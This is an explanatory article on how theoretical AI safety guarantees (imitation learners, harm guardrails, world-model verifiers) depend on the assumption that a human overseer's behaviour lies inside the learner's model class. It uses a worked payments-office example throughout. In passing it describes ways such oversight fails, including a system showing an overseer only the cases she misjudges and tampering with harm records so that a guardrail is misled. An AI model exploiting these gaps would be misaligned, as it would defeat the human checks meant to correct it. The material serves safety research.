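# Realizability assumptions about human overseers in theoretical safety guarantees

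## What it means for a human to lie inside a model class

A theoretical safety guarantee is a theorem about how an AI system will behave, such as that it will rarely cause a disaster or that it will do almost as well as a person it learns from. Many of these theorems involve a human overseer who demonstrates the task, answers the system's questions or judges its work. The system learns from the overseer's decisions, and the theorem limits how bad the outcome can be. To prove this limit, theorists usually assume that the overseer's behaviour exactly matches one of the candidate descriptions the system can consider. In learning theory, this assumption is called realizability.

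Realizability began as a simplifying assumption in the study of ordinary prediction, but in a safety theorem it is a factual claim about a human being, and several researchers doubt it. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) calls it impractical and notes how much of the theory of learning from demonstrations relies on it. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls it unreasonable when human annotators supply the expert feedback.

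### Three models of one overseer

Suppose an AI system handles payment requests at a company. An employee, the overseer, approves or refuses each one, and the system has to learn to decide as she would.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. "Refuse anything above 1,000 dollars" is a policy. The rule may depend on everything that has happened so far. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) define policies this way in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, so an overseer who becomes stricter after a fraud can still count as following a single policy throughout.

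The *hypothesis class*, also called the policy class or model class and written Π, is the set of candidate policies the learner can consider. Here it has three members:

- always approve;
- refuse if the sum exceeds 100;
- refuse if the sum exceeds 1,000.

*Realizability* means that the overseer's true policy is one of the three models, and *misspecification* means that none of them describes her exactly. A single request on which she differs from all three puts her outside the class.

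Suppose she approves a request for 500 dollars. The model with the limit of 100 predicted a refusal, so the learner discards it. She then refuses a request for 5,000, which rules out "always approve" and leaves one model in the version space, the set of models that fit all the answers so far. If realizability holds, that model is her policy, and after two answers the learner can correctly predict her response to every possible request.

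The next invoice is for 40 dollars, and she refuses it because the company paid the same invoice last week. All three models approve 40 dollars, so the version space is now empty and the learner has no model of her. Her refusal is ordinary, but no model in the class accounts for duplicate invoices.

An empty version space shows the learner that its model class is misspecified. If no duplicate had appeared during training, her decisions would have matched the 1,000-dollar rule a thousand times in a row, and the learner would then have paid the first duplicate without consulting anyone. The model class would have been just as misspecified, but the learner would have had no sign of it.

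### What the assumption buys

Theorists want realizability because it lets them infer from a model's fit to past data that it will match the human in future. Part of this inference holds without realizability, because enough data will usually rule out a bad model whoever the human is. If requests arrive at random, a model that disagrees with the overseer on one request in a hundred has a probability of 0.99 to the power 500, or about 0.7%, of matching the overseer on all of 500 requests.

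Realizability adds the assumption that the set contains a correct model. That model never errs, so it is never eliminated and the version space is never empty. If every surviving model predicts that the overseer would approve a request, she would, because one of those models is correct. This inference doesn't require new requests to resemble earlier ones. Realizability also limits the total number of errors. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least one model, so a learner with these three models can be wrong at most twice, or once if it always follows the majority of the surviving models, even if an adversary picks the requests.

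Some safety algorithms rely directly on this inference. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, study a learner that can *abstain*, meaning that it stops or hands over to the human. The learner follows one policy from the version space, checks it against a small set of others called validators, and stops at the first disagreement. The basic method assumes that the demonstrator is in the class. Without that assumption, the version space may not contain the demonstrator, so agreement among the validators no longer establishes what the demonstrator would do. For that case, the paper uses a softer rule with a weaker guarantee.

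The class of all possible approve-or-refuse rules must contain the overseer's, but a learner using it cannot generalize beyond the cases it has seen. After any number of answers, half of the rules consistent with those answers approve the next new case and half refuse it. Cohen and colleagues offer a compromise, a class of all computable policies in which longer programs start with less credence. They concede that a computational model of a demonstrator will still never match the real one exactly.

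Realizability faces a further obstacle if the human can see the predictions. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they reason about, points out that when agents predict one another, realizability can be inconsistent as well as unrealistic. It gives the example of a map of a road still under construction, whose builders read the map and build so as to prove it wrong. Similarly, if an overseer reads the system's forecast of her answer and deliberately does the opposite, no forecast she sees can be correct.

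### Prior weight and KL divergence

Cohen and colleagues note that a learner cannot eliminate models after a single error if the human sometimes acts at random. Suppose the overseer approves 90% of routine requests and refuses the rest for no reason anyone can find. A refusal does not show that a model giving refusal a 10% chance is wrong. A Bayesian learner therefore shifts credence between models instead of eliminating them.

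A Bayesian learner starts by giving each model a *prior weight*, its probability before any data. Suppose "always approve" gets 1/2, and the limits of 100 and 1,000 dollars get 1/4 each. After the overseer approves 500 dollars, the weights are 2/3 for "always approve", zero for the limit of 100 and 1/3 for the limit of 1,000. After she refuses 5,000, the limit of 1,000 has all the weight. When she then refuses a 40-dollar invoice, the only remaining model gives that refusal probability zero, so applying Bayes' rule would mean dividing by zero.

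We write *w* for the prior weight of the human's true policy, which is 1/4 if the overseer follows the 1,000-dollar rule and zero if her policy is outside the class. In Bayesian terms, realizability means that *w* is greater than zero, a condition game theorists describe by saying that the prior contains a "grain of truth". Error bounds for Bayesian learners typically grow with 1/*w* or the logarithm of 1/*w*, so they give no guarantee when *w* is zero.

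How fast credence moves towards the truth depends on the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler). For a true distribution P and a model Q it is

D(P‖Q) = E[log P(x)/Q(x)], with x drawn from P.

This is the average log-likelihood advantage of the truth over the model per observation, and it is zero only when the two agree. If the overseer approves 90% of routine requests and a model predicts 99%, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.90/0.99) + 0.1 × ln(0.10/0.01), or about 0.144. Over 50 decisions that adds up to 7.2, so the likelihood ratio will typically be about 1,400 to one in favour of the true description. The divergence is infinite for any model that gives zero probability to something she sometimes does, as all three of the original models do once she refuses duplicates.

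### Regret, agnostic guarantees and distance from the class

*Regret* is the gap between the learner's result and that of some comparator, so its meaning depends on which comparator the theorist chose. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) measures it against a *mentor*, a human who answers a *query* by showing what they would do in the current situation. The mentor need not be optimal. If the mentor wrongly pays 20 invoices in a thousand and the system wrongly pays 25, the system's regret is five. A system with zero regret would still wrongly pay 20.

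An *agnostic guarantee* does without realizability and uses the best member of the class as the comparator. One example holds for any Bayesian learner. As *Embedded Agency* explains, its total loss in predicting the data, measured in log-likelihood, exceeds that of any given model by at most the logarithm of one over that model's prior weight, whether or not any model is true. With a prior weight of 1/4 the excess is at most 1.39 over the learner's whole life. That is a strong promise about keeping up with the 1,000-dollar rule. If duplicates make up 2% of requests, however, the rule itself is wrong about the overseer 2% of the time, and a learner can honour the guarantee while paying every duplicate. (How many more examples a learner needs without realizability is a matter for a later section.)

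The *misspecification level* Δ is the distance between the human and the best member of the class, and its value depends on how that distance is measured. Goel and colleagues use the probability that the best policy departs from the expert at least once in an episode, calculated for the training and test environments, and take the larger of the two values. If the best model differs from the overseer on one request in a thousand, Δ is 0.1% when measured per request but about 18% when measured as the chance of at least one departure over a day of 200 independent requests.

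A large Δ may also be harmless. In *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) compared a large language model with a much smaller one trained on its outputs, using competition mathematics problems. Based on answer length alone, the total variation distance between the two models (the largest gap in the probability they assign to any event) was at least 30%, but their accuracy differed by only 5.5 percentage points. Most of the difference between them had no bearing on correctness. A bound that depends on distance from the human will be too pessimistic in such cases.

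### Realizable, consistent and good

Readers of safety theorems easily confuse three independent claims about the human: that she is in the model class, that she gives the same answer to the same request, and that her answers are good.

| Overseer | In the three-model class? | Consistent? | Good? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approves everything unread | Yes | Yes | No |
| Refuses sums above 1,000, and all duplicates | No | Yes | Yes |
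| Tosses a coin over each request | No, but yes if the class gains "approve with probability 1/2" | No | No |
| Telephones the supplier when something looks odd | No | Only to someone who hears the calls | Yes |

Careful papers separate their claims about the human. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) distinguishes assuming that the demonstrator belongs to a known class from assuming that the reward function does, and treats the demonstrator's optimality separately from both. Plaut and colleagues add in a footnote that realizability implies nothing about how much reward the mentor's policy will earn.

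A person can behave randomly and still lie inside a model class. In a toy example from Cohen and colleagues, a travel agent picks restaurants for three clients by setting four yes-or-no features, such as whether the place should have a Michelin star. She works by intuition, sends the same client to different kinds of restaurant on different nights, and could not write down her own probabilities. She is still realizable, because each of the twelve probabilities behind her choices is 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and the class contains all 531,441 combinations of these values. If one of her probabilities were 0.5, she would be outside the class. Human error is also commonly modeled as random. A *Boltzmann-rational* person chooses each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value times a rationality parameter β, so worse options are less likely but never impossible. A class can contain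 someone who errs in exactly this pattern but may exclude someone who errs just as often in a different one.

A perfect expert can be unrealizable too. Zhang and colleagues prove this with a construction in which the expert always earns the maximum reward and the learner's class also contains a policy that does. But the expert mostly picks a good action that no policy in the class can pick, and only rarely picks the good action that the learner could copy. A learner that only watches may then need a number of demonstrations that grows without limit as the useful ones become rarer. The paper's experiments with language models as teachers are consistent with this. On school mathematics problems, students trained on samples from a model of their own family matched their teacher. Students trained on samples from a far more capable outside model, which was right more than 95% of the time, fell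 well short of that model.

Experts often perform well because they have information the learner lacks. *Better than Your Teacher* (2024) analyses this as a trade-off in which an expert who uses more privileged information performs better but is harder to represent in the learner's class. If the overseer who telephones suppliers approves 40 dollars on Monday and refuses 40 dollars on Tuesday, she will look erratic to a system that sees only amounts. The company could make her realizable by forbidding the calls, but she would then catch less fraud.

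### Why the gap matters more for safety

A model that matches a person 99.9% of the time is excellent by the standards of ordinary prediction, but that figure doesn't measure how well it handles rare cases. Suppose 10,000 payment requests include ten frauds, all of which the overseer would refuse. A model that errs on 0.1% of requests, spread evenly, would let through an average of 0.01 frauds. A model that matches her on every honest request but misses every fraud has the same error rate and lets through all ten. Testing on a random sample may not distinguish the two models either, since a sample of 500 requests has about a 61% chance of containing no fraud.

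Errors cluster like this in practice, at least among AI models. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested 34 models on medical questions and ranked the questions by how often they led to high-risk errors. Each of the 15 worst questions led to such errors in more than half of the models. On the very worst, all 34 answered wrongly and 33 made a high-risk error, so no vote among them could have found the right answer. These were not models of an overseer, but the result is a reason for caution about treating agreement between candidates as evidence of safety. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues more generally that when losses have a long tail, researchers should measure the tail, which the mean does not summarise.

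A low average error is enough in some settings. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), a draft argument that an AI research assistant would be safe to deploy, relies on a small error rate only where it would take many bad actions to cause an unacceptable outcome. The authors accept that the argument fails where a few would be enough. They hope that human error may be rarer where mistakes would be more severe, leaving only errors of little consequence. This is plausible for a person's own mistakes, since people take more care when more is at stake. It is less reassuring about how well a model fits the person, because taking more care usually means departing from routine, for example by asking a colleague, and a simple model class describes routine behavior best.

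## How to find the assumption about the human in a safety theorem

The assumption is easy to find in Cohen and colleagues' paper. Just before their first theorem, they state that the demonstrator's policy is in the class, label this "Realizability" and apply it to the whole paper. Other authors put the assumption in the description of the setting or in the definition of a constant, and an abstract may omit it. In an earlier version of the abstract for *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio states that the results hold "assuming a sufficiently broad prior". A later version omits the phrase, although the theorems still depend on the prior.

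### Five questions to ask of a theorem

1. What mathematical object stands for the human?
2. What set must that object belong to?
3. Does the algorithm have to know the set?
4. Which constant in the bound measures the human's place in the set?
5. What happens to the bound as that constant gets worse?

The object that represents the human is usually a policy, but it can also be a goal, a series of judgements or one part of a model of the world. Its inputs matter as much as its type because they limit which overseers it can represent. For example, a policy that depends only on the current payment request cannot represent an overseer whose decisions also depend on last week's invoices.

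A reader can find the set by looking for the symbol that stands for the truth, often marked with a star or a superscript, and checking which set the paper places it in.

The third question is whether an engineer has to supply what the theorem assumes or it only has to be true. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) presents an algorithm that must be given the class of policies its mentor might follow, so an engineer has to write that class down. The paper also assumes a limit on how much worse the mentor's action for one situation can be in a similar one, but the algorithm can run without being given its value.

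The constant is most often a prior weight, a dimension or an error rate. A dimension measures how rich the class is. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of cases on which policies in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that an adversary who picks the cases can force on the best possible learner when the class contains the true policy. The two can differ greatly. For example, the class of all rules "refuse anything above *t* dollars", where *t* is any real number, has a VC dimension of one but an infinite Littlestone dimension, because the adversary can keep asking about a sum between the highest approval and the lowest refusal. If sums come in whole cents up to 10,000 dollars, the Littlestone dimension drops to 19.

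An error rate is the share of decisions on which a trained predictor differs from the human, so a bound that uses it can hold without realizability. The theorem then does not establish whether any predictor in the class can reach a low error rate.

For the fifth question, suppose the prior halves a policy's weight *w* for each extra bit of program length, and the human's policy is ten bits longer than the designers expected. A bound proportional to the natural logarithm of 1/*w* increases by an added 6.9 times its constant factor. A bound proportional to 1/*w* becomes 1,024 times larger. A bound proportional to the fourth power of 1/*w*, which is effectively what Cohen and colleagues obtain for their conservative imitator, becomes about a trillion times larger. All three bounds are finite whenever *w* is positive, so finiteness alone is a weak guarantee.

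### Four forms of the premise

The premise about the human usually takes one of four forms. Here πʰ is the human's policy, and a star marks the truth.

| Premise | Formal line | In the payments office |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known class | πʰ ∈ Π | The overseer follows one of the three listed rules |
| Known choice rule | πʰ = f(θ*) for some θ* ∈ Θ, with f known | She weighs fraud against late payment in a known way, and only the weights are unknown |
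| Bounded error | Pr[J(x) ≠ J*(x)] ≤ ε | At most 1% of her verdicts J differ from the correct verdicts J* |
| World model | τ* ∈ M and P(τ*) > 0 | Some theory in the prior gives the right probabilities for invoices, suppliers and her |

Theorems about imitators and mentors generally use the known-class premise.

The known-choice-rule premise applies to systems that infer a person's goal from her choices, for example by treating her as Boltzmann-rational. The premise is stronger than it may look, because even if the set of goals Θ is enormous, the human must still turn goals into choices exactly as the choice rule f prescribes. If f makes her errors depend only on how close the options are in value, no goal in Θ can describe someone who errs mainly on Friday afternoons.

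The bounded-error premise appears in theorems about human judges, including those who decide debates between AI systems. It requires no account of how the judge thinks, but it does assume that a correct verdict exists. The reader also has to check which cases the error rate covers. Suppose the overseer would misjudge 100 of 10,000 possible requests. Her error rate on a random request is 1%, but a system that can search for her mistakes could show her only those 100, raising her error rate to 100%.

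The world-model premise is the broadest, and it is the one in which the human is hardest to spot.

### A harm bound built from plausible theories

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guardrail, a check that runs before each action of an AI agent and rejects the action if it is too likely to cause harm. But nobody knows the true probability of harm. In the paper's analogy, one member of a committee of wise people has the correct theory of the world, but nobody knows which. A majority vote could go against that member, but if the committee adopts the highest estimate of harm that any member gives, it can't underestimate the risk.

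Formally, the committee is a finite or countable set M of theories. Each theory assigns probabilities to the observations and, for any proposed action, a probability of harm. The system is a Bayesian learner, and the true theory τ* must be in M with prior weight P(τ*) > 0.

The human can enter this setting in two places. In the paper's main illustration, a theory covers both the policy that produced the data and how the world responds to actions. If the data record a person's decisions, the true theory has to include her policy. The setting also requires information about whether harm occurred, which a person might provide. The paper leaves the design of that process to future work.

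The first result covers independent observations from a fixed distribution. With enough data, the posterior concentrates on the true theory. After some finite number of observations N, if the guardrail picks the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm, that theory's harm estimate will be at least as high as the true one. The theorem guarantees that N exists but gives no value for it, so an engineer cannot tell when the protection begins.

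The more general result allows observations to depend on one another and holds from the start. Its proof tracks the inverse of the truth's posterior probability. Let *p* be the current posterior of the truth, P*(z) the probability that the true theory gives to the next observation z, and m(z) the average probability over all theories, weighted by their posteriors. After z, the inverse posterior is m(z) / (p P*(z)). Its expected value is

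Σ P*(z) × m(z) / (p P*(z)) = Σ m(z) / p ≤ 1/p,

where the sum runs over observations that are possible under the truth.

So the inverse posterior does not rise on average. A positive quantity with this property has probability at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the truth never falls below δP(τ*). Realizability makes the cancellation possible because it means the distribution that generates the data is one of the theories the learner is weighing.

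The guardrail next builds a set of plausible theories by ranking all theories by posterior probability and keeping each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and the theories ranked above it. That combined probability is at most one, so if α is less than δP(τ*), the true theory τ* stays in the set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. The highest harm estimate in the set is then an upper bound on the true probability of harm.

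Suppose an invoice arrives with a new bank account number, and the system has four theories.

| Theory | Posterior | Probability that paying causes harm | Kept at α = 0.01? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The supplier changed banks | 0.900 | 0.001 | Yes |
| A clerk mistyped the number | 0.080 | 0.002 | Yes |
| An employee of the supplier is diverting payments | 0.015 | 0.200 | Yes |
| A criminal sent the invoice | 0.005 | 0.900 | No |

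The average estimate of harm is about 0.9%, so a guardrail that compared the average with a 5% threshold would allow the payment. The guardrail in the theorem blocks the payment because the highest estimate in the plausible set is 20%. But with α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the guarantee applies only if the true theory had a prior weight above 0.2. If its prior weight was 0.02, α has to be below 0.001. The theory involving the criminal then enters the plausible set, and the highest estimate rises to 90%.

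If the designer knows to lower α, a low prior weight therefore makes the system less useful but preserves the guarantee. If the designer overestimates the weight, the system keeps running without the guarantee, and the designer cannot detect this from the calculation. Cohen and colleagues, whose imitator uses the same kind of plausible set, say they cannot offer general guidance on estimating the weight.

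Bengio, Cohen and their co-authors tested the guardrail on a simulated game with ten possible actions, where the game "explodes" if a reward exceeds a threshold. The 1,024 possible reward rules had equal prior weight, so a 95% guarantee requires α below about 0.00005. When α was close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, and the agent rarely died but earned little. At large values of α, the highest risk estimate in the set was still above the true risk much more often than the theorem guarantees. For actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, however, that estimate was usually too low, so the good overall result came from less dangerous actions. The true rule was always among the 1,024, so the experiment measured how much reward the agent lost to caution but did not test what happens when realizability fails.

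Bengio and colleagues note that when the data are independent and the truth is outside M, the posterior concentrates on the theories with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. Those theories may be wrong about harm. Suppose M contains two theories with equal prior weight, and each request yields one decision by the overseer and one record of whether the request was fraudulent. One theory correctly puts fraud at 1% but predicts that the overseer approves 99% of routine requests, when she approves 90%. The other is right about her but puts fraud at 0.1%. The error about the overseer lowers expected log-likelihood by 0.144 per request, and the error about fraud lowers it by only 0.014. After 50 requests, the odds will typically be about 680 to one against the theory that is right about fraud. After about 160, that theory will typically have left the plausible set even if α is one in a billion.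 The guardrail would then rely on a fraud rate ten times too low, because the theory with the correct fraud rate had the worse model of the overseer.

Records of harm raise a related problem, because one theory may define harm as what really happened and another as what the records show. While the records are accurate, no data can distinguish the two. If the records become inaccurate, the theory about records will fit the data better. With a small enough α, both theories are likely to stay in the plausible set until the first inaccurate record. During that time, the guardrail could block an action that tampers with the records, as long as the theory about real harm counts tampering as harmful.

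### World models that have to include people

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a broader framework with three components: a world model, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves or bounds how well the AI system meets the specification within the world model. The world model must cover all potential future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the specification and, if feasible, err on the side of including too much. Where safety depends on what people do, this requirement is another instance of the world-model premise.

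The paper questions whether anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate. It suggests giving the world model a set of possible behaviours for each person and having the verifier check the specification against every one. The person's actual behaviour still has to be in the set, but the system no longer has to learn which one it is, so the set can be large and needs no prior weights. However, the verifier can assume only what all the behaviours have in common. If one of them is approving everything unread, the proof can't rely on the overseer to stop any fraud.

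Dalrymple and colleagues show how a guarantee could allow for an imperfect world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is safe in the model for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.1%, this lower bound is about 90% over 100 steps and 37% over 1,000. They answer the objection that the world may be too complex to model by arguing that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world and that a world model makes them explicit. This is a fair defence of the method, but the guarantee still needs a value for ε, which for human behaviour has to come from evidence about people.

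More recent work starts from errors in the world model. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, warns that an inaccurate prediction can make an unsafe action look acceptable. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a method that estimates the model's prediction error during deployment and corrects the safety estimate to reduce overconfidence. The method doesn't model a human. A similar correction for a model of an overseer would work only if her real decisions could be observed soon enough to compare with the predictions.

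The most direct successor to the Bayesian-oracle paper is *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). It proposes a "Scientist AI", which makes predictions without pursuing goals and is trained to approximate a Bayesian posterior over statements about the world. Most human statements enter the data as "this person claimed X", so the system does not have to assume that people are right, but it does need a causal model that can explain why they say what they say. The paper gives every causal model in its class a positive prior weight and requires at least one to be correct. Bengio and colleagues defend this requirement by pointing out that natural language, mathematics and computer code of unlimited length can express every known scientific model. That is a good reason to think a correct model exists, but not that it has much prior weight,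 because they favour a prior that falls exponentially with description length, and a correct model of a world full of people would be very long.

The paper's main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. Its formula contains no prior weight for the truth because the paper defines "dangerous" by the expected harm under the posterior, not the harm that would occur. The paper states that its theorems do not settle whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement from LawZero, the nonprofit behind the work, likewise calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions and "not an absolute guarantee". When a theorem seems to have no realizability assumption, it helps to check whether the probabilities in its conclusion come from the world or from the learner's own model.

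### Premises that accompany realizability

A theorem can also fail when the class is right, because other premises about the human are false. Four of these are common.

The human's policy must not change. A fixed policy can still describe an overseer who becomes stricter after a fraud if it depends on the whole history. In the model of Plaut and colleagues, the mentor's action depends only on the current input, so this overseer violates the assumption unless that input includes the earlier fraud. The Scientist AI paper requires every future variable to share its causal mechanism with some past variable. This is plausible for the laws of physics, but less so for an approval rule that a company may rewrite next year.

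Some theorems also require the human to be deterministic. In Plaut and colleagues' model, for example, the mentor always gives the same answer to the same input. Cohen and colleagues report that Syed and Schapire's earlier analysis of imitation needs a slightly weaker condition, which is that some deterministic policy can come arbitrarily close to the demonstrator's performance.

The learner must observe everything relevant that the human observes. Papers seldom state this assumption separately, because it follows from writing the human's policy as a function of a history that both share. Suppose ten odd-looking requests arrive, four of them fraudulent, and the overseer phones the suppliers and approves only the six honest ones. A learner without access to the calls would see her approve 60% of such requests, seemingly at random. An imitator that approves each request with 60% probability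 will also approve six on average, but an average of 2.4 of those will be fraudulent.

Finally, the world must respond to an action the same way whether the human or the machine chose it. Cohen and colleagues call such a setting "fair" and rely on it for their strongest results, including the bound on the probability of bad events. Their definition also requires that the demonstrator's decisions not depend on which earlier actions were the machine's. Both conditions can fail. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a self-driving car's safety record may stop being valid if human drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. In the payments office, fraudsters may send more invoices once they learn that software approves them, and the overseer may read less carefully once she sees the software handle most requests without her.

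## Guarantees for imitating a human

The most direct way to use a trusted person is to build a machine that does what she would do. The machine needs only a model of her choices, not a theory of what is good, and an accurate copy should be about as safe as she is. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) defend this approach on the grounds that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a machine that did so would be imitating humans very poorly. The theorems in this section address the separate question of how accurate the copy will be in unfamiliar situations.

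Most earlier theorems about imitation assume that the learner acts in repeated episodes of T steps and that the world restarts after each one, so the effects of a mistake end with its episode. In their review of this work, Cohen and colleagues cite a 2010 result by Ross and Bagnell. If a classifier errs on a share ε of the situations the demonstrator meets, the bound on the imitator's errors grows with T²ε, because one mistake can lead to situations the demonstrator never visited. With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, T²ε is 10. A 2011 method by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell does not assume realizability, but it needs restarts and a limit on how bad any outcome can be. Cohen and colleagues want a guarantee that needs neither, and realizability, their Assumption 1, is one of the assumptions they make to get it.

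### How the conservative imitator chooses

At every step the imitator goes through the same procedure:

1. It updates its posterior over the policies in Π. Only the human's own decisions count as evidence.
2. It keeps a "top set" of policies, using the threshold α just as the guardrail in the previous section does to pick its plausible theories. The top set never has more than 1/α members.
3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any policy in the top set gives to the human choosing that action. It takes the action with that probability.
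4. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than one. With the leftover probability, written θ, it queries the human, who then chooses.

Suppose the payments system has three models of the overseer's response to a routine request.

| Model | Posterior | Approves | Refuses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lenient | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Moderate | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Strict | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

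If α is 0.1, the strict model drops out, since its weight is less than a tenth of the total. The imitator approves with probability 0.80, refuses with probability 0.10 and asks with probability 0.10. If α is 0.01, the strict model stays in, the probability of approving without asking falls to 0.30, and the probability of asking rises to 0.60. A lower α makes the system more cautious and takes up more of the overseer's time.

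If α is 0.1 and the moderate model is true, the total probability of approval, counting the queries, is 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.88, which is 1.1 times the overseer's own rate. In general, while the true policy is in the top set, no action is more than 1 + θ times as likely as it would be with the human in charge, and an action she would never take has probability zero.

### Three theorems and the role of the prior weight

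The true policy stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − α/*w* (Theorem 2 in the paper). The proof uses the same inverse-posterior argument as the harm bound in the previous section. The argument still holds when the imitator acts alone, because the posterior does not change on those steps. If *w* is zero, the inverse posterior is infinite from the start and the argument does not apply.

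Theorem 1 limits the querying. With |A| for the number of possible actions,

E[Σ θ³] ≤ |A| × α⁻³ × (24/*w* + 12),

where the sum runs over the imitator's whole unlimited life. Because the sum is finite, queries must become rarer, but they need not stop. If θ were 1/√t at step t, for example, the sum of cubes would be finite. The imitator would ask about 2,000 questions in its first million steps and would keep asking forever.

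This proof uses the truth's prior weight, *w*, in only one inequality. Each model's score is its prior weight times the probability it assigned to all the data so far. The *n* best models have, by definition, the highest combined score of any *n* models, so their score is at least that of the truth alone, which is *w* times the true probability of the data. The proof divides by this quantity, so 1/*w* appears in the bound. If *w* is zero, the inequality reduces to the statement that the combined score is not negative.

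From there, Cohen and colleagues show that a weighted average of the top models has squared prediction errors that add up to at most 6/*w* + 3. But the imitator relies on individual models, and a model with only a share α of the average can be wrong by about 1/α times as much. Squaring that gives a factor of α⁻², and there may be 1/α such models, which raises the factor to α⁻³. The cube on θ arises because the learner sees the human's choice only when it asks, so the bound on errors counts each squared disagreement in proportion to θ.

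Theorem 5 is the safety result. Cohen and colleagues argue that a rise in the probability of a disaster from one in a billion to 1% matters far more than a rise from 1% to 2%, since people usually have strong reasons for keeping an event very unlikely. They therefore bound how likely such an event can become. Let *p* be the probability of a bad event within *t* steps if the human makes every decision. Let *q* be the probability that the event happens under the imitator while the true policy stays in the top set. The published formula is unwieldy, but it follows from a simpler inequality in the proof:

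*q* × exp(−(*t*²*s*/*q*)^(1/3)) ≤ *p*,

where *s* is the right-hand side of Theorem 1. Each step can multiply the probability of the event by at most 1 + θ, and Theorem 1 limits how much these factors can accumulate. As *p* approaches zero, so does the bound on *q*, but only as fast as one over the cube of log(1/*p*). It falls this slowly because Theorem 1 limits querying only on average, and the bad event might be precisely the rare case in which querying goes on far longer than usual. The theorem also requires the fairness condition from the previous section. To bound the total probability of the bad event, one must add α/*w* for the chance that the true policy leaves the top set.

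All three results become vacuous as *w* goes to zero. If α stays fixed, α/*w* eventually exceeds one and Theorem 2 gives no guarantee. If the designer lowers α in proportion to *w*, Theorem 2 still gives a useful bound, but *s* grows as the fourth power of 1/*w*, and the other two bounds soon exceed the largest possible values of the quantities they limit.

### The toy example in numbers

The travel agent from the first section shows how large these bounds are in practice. She has 17 actions: recommending one of 16 combinations of restaurant features, or doing nothing. A client wants a recommendation on three steps in eight, or about 12,300 requests in 2¹⁵ = 32,768 steps. The imitator starts with all 531,441 models and α = 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 random seeds, it made 487 ± 53 queries, about one for every 25 requests.

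In this example, a client would leave if some other pattern of taste explained the recommendations she receives more than 100 times better than her own does. A client who always wants a Michelin-starred restaurant would leave after a single recommendation without a star. No client left in any of the runs.

The paper prints the posterior from step 1,000 of one run. For one combination of features for the second client, the models in the top set gave probabilities from 0.111 to 0.444. The best-supported model gave 0.222, and the imitator used 0.111. Repeating this for the other combinations gives a probability of about 63% that the imitator would ask about this client's next restaurant, although it had already seen 44 of the agent's choices for her.

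Cohen and colleagues do not evaluate their bounds for this example. The following figures come from an independent calculation that gives every model equal prior weight, so *w* is 1/531,441.

| Theorem | What it gives here | For comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2: truth stays in the top set | Fails with probability at most 5 × 10⁻⁹ | No client left in 20 runs |
| 1: limited querying | Sum of θ³ is at most 2 × 10⁵⁰ | The sum cannot exceed 32,768 in a run of this length |
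| 5: unlikely events stay unlikely | Says something only if *p* is below e^(−6 × 10¹⁹) | Every possible history has a probability above e^(−240,000) |

The figure for Theorem 2 is useful because it means that, except with a probability of about five in a billion, the imitator never does anything the agent would never do, such as sending a client who insists on a star to a restaurant without one. The bound on querying is useless at this scale because it allows a query at every step for about 10⁵⁰ steps. Theorem 5 doesn't cover any bad event that has any chance of happening with the agent in charge, because no such event is unlikely enough to qualify.

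The bounds are still too loose to be useful with less extreme numbers. If a long period of pure observation raised the weight of the true policy to 1/2, and the designer accepted a 1% chance of failure by setting α to 0.005, the bound on the sum of θ³ with 17 actions would still be about eight billion. An engineer would therefore have to run the system and count its queries to learn how often it will interrupt people. The 487 queries in the experiment suggest that the looseness comes from the proof rather than the algorithm, and the paper leaves open whether the dependence on α can be improved. But the simulated agent was in the class by construction, so the experiment provides no evidence about a real one.

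### A class of all programs

Using the class of all computable policies, introduced in the first section, seems to remove the problem. Programs are countable, so a prior that favors short programs can still give every computable policy positive weight. Anyone who believes that some program describes the human can then accept Assumption 1 without knowing which program.

The drawback appears in *w*. If the designer keeps the chance of failure constant, each extra bit in the shortest program for the human makes the bound on querying 16 times larger. The length of that program also depends on the programming language, and according to the paper, there are no clear criteria for choosing one. The paper restricts the class to programs that run in linear time, which makes the imitator computable in principle, but it would still have to weigh an astronomical number of programs at every step.

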